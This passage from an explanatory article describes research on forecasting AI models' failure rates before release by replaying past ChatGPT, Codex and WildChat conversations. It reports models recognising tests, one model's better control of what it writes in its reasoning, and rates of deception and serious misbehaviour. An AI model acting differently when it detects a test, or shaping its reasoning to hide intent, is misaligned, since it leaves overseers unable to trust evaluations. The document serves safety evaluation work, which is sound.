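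- A, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations
- B, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations
- C, the real rate

The same model wrote the replies behind B and C, in conversations from the same release, so a gap between them points to the test environment. A and B come from the same environment, so a gap between them reflects the change in conversations. The two errors multiply to give the full one:

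A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

In an invented example, the real rate is 40, the second simulation gives 10 and the forecast is 8. The environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 4 and the change in conversations lowers it by another factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. If the forecast had been 20, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and it would have been too low by a factor of 2.

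For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

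The smaller effect of changed conversations is encouraging for testing on past data, but the conditions were favourable because the releases were a few months apart and the product and most of its uses stayed the same. The researchers also found that failure rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks instead of a long period.

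Developers can check the environment before release by having the current model rewrite replies in its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. The median error for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, was 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be chance.

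The report also forecasts changes in failure rates by comparing simulations of the two models. If the environment hides half of each model's failures, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct. But the comparison does not work if the environment affects the two models differently.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats because they edit files, run programs and send network requests. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services.

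They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

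A simulation can look realistic to a judge and still produce the wrong failure rates, so OpenAI also compared simulated rates with real ones. When GPT-5.4 rewrote its own coding work, the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on an older model's data.

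### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot run the main version of this test because OpenAI's conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in the new replies with the real rates from ChatGPT.

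For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failure-rate forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were useful even though the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, but individual forecasts could be far off. In an analysis of five models and 19 kinds of failure, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

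Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories for six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for eight categories that include these six, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. Larger errors for these six are not surprising, because about 67% of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

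Outsiders also cannot read the models' full written reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without this reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain, the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also ranked with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to search for serious misbehaviour, the two orders almost matched. They may match only because both methods measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have been "marking its own homework". A different judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

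### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Its failure rate in the test is then a poor guide to its failure rate in deployment, even if the test covers the right tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already affected the results of tests that check whether models behave as intended.

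To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of records from each group of conventional tests. Its reasons were mostly obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

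These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it thinks about tests unprompted, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. All the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what makes models mention tests in simulated conversations. One cause given in the reply was tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. These also occur in real use.

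The match was much worse for a later model doing coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 tasks from employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra and Sol did the same tasks, so part of the increase must come from the model rather than the simulation.

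Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness of testing does not explain the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

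Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs in Apollo's artificial scenarios, depending on how much the model reasoned. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence either way. This concern is weaker for replayed ChatGPT conversations, where GPT-5.2 showed little sign of recognising a test, but this may not hold for later models.

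### What the forecasts have not been tested on

The forecasts and the measured rates rely on the same grader, so comparing them cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 20, although the true rate is 40. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but it acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 report that the grader for fabricated facts wrongly flags some replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category.

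The study also left out a good deal of the models' use: temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, conversations from people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and use through other companies' products. People may discuss more sensitive matters in temporary chats, and businesses may set longer or more technical tasks, so the close match for the included conversations is not evidence of a match for the excluded ones.

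Each simulation covers only one reply and keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it can miss how a new model might gradually lead a user somewhere the old one would not have. The comparison of A with B captures some of this effect, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Both results come from models that were fairly similar to their predecessors, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending them to a model that can suddenly do something new. For example, if a release lets people connect ChatGPT to their bank accounts, earlier conversations will not show how people use that feature.

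OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and reweighting the results, as described in the earlier section on rare events. But this cannot help with a failure that no old conversation would trigger.

The method needs more releases with checkable forecasts. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's move from difficult prompts to rates in real use, but complained that changes of method make many of OpenAI's measurements incompatible with those in earlier reports. For example, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future reports.
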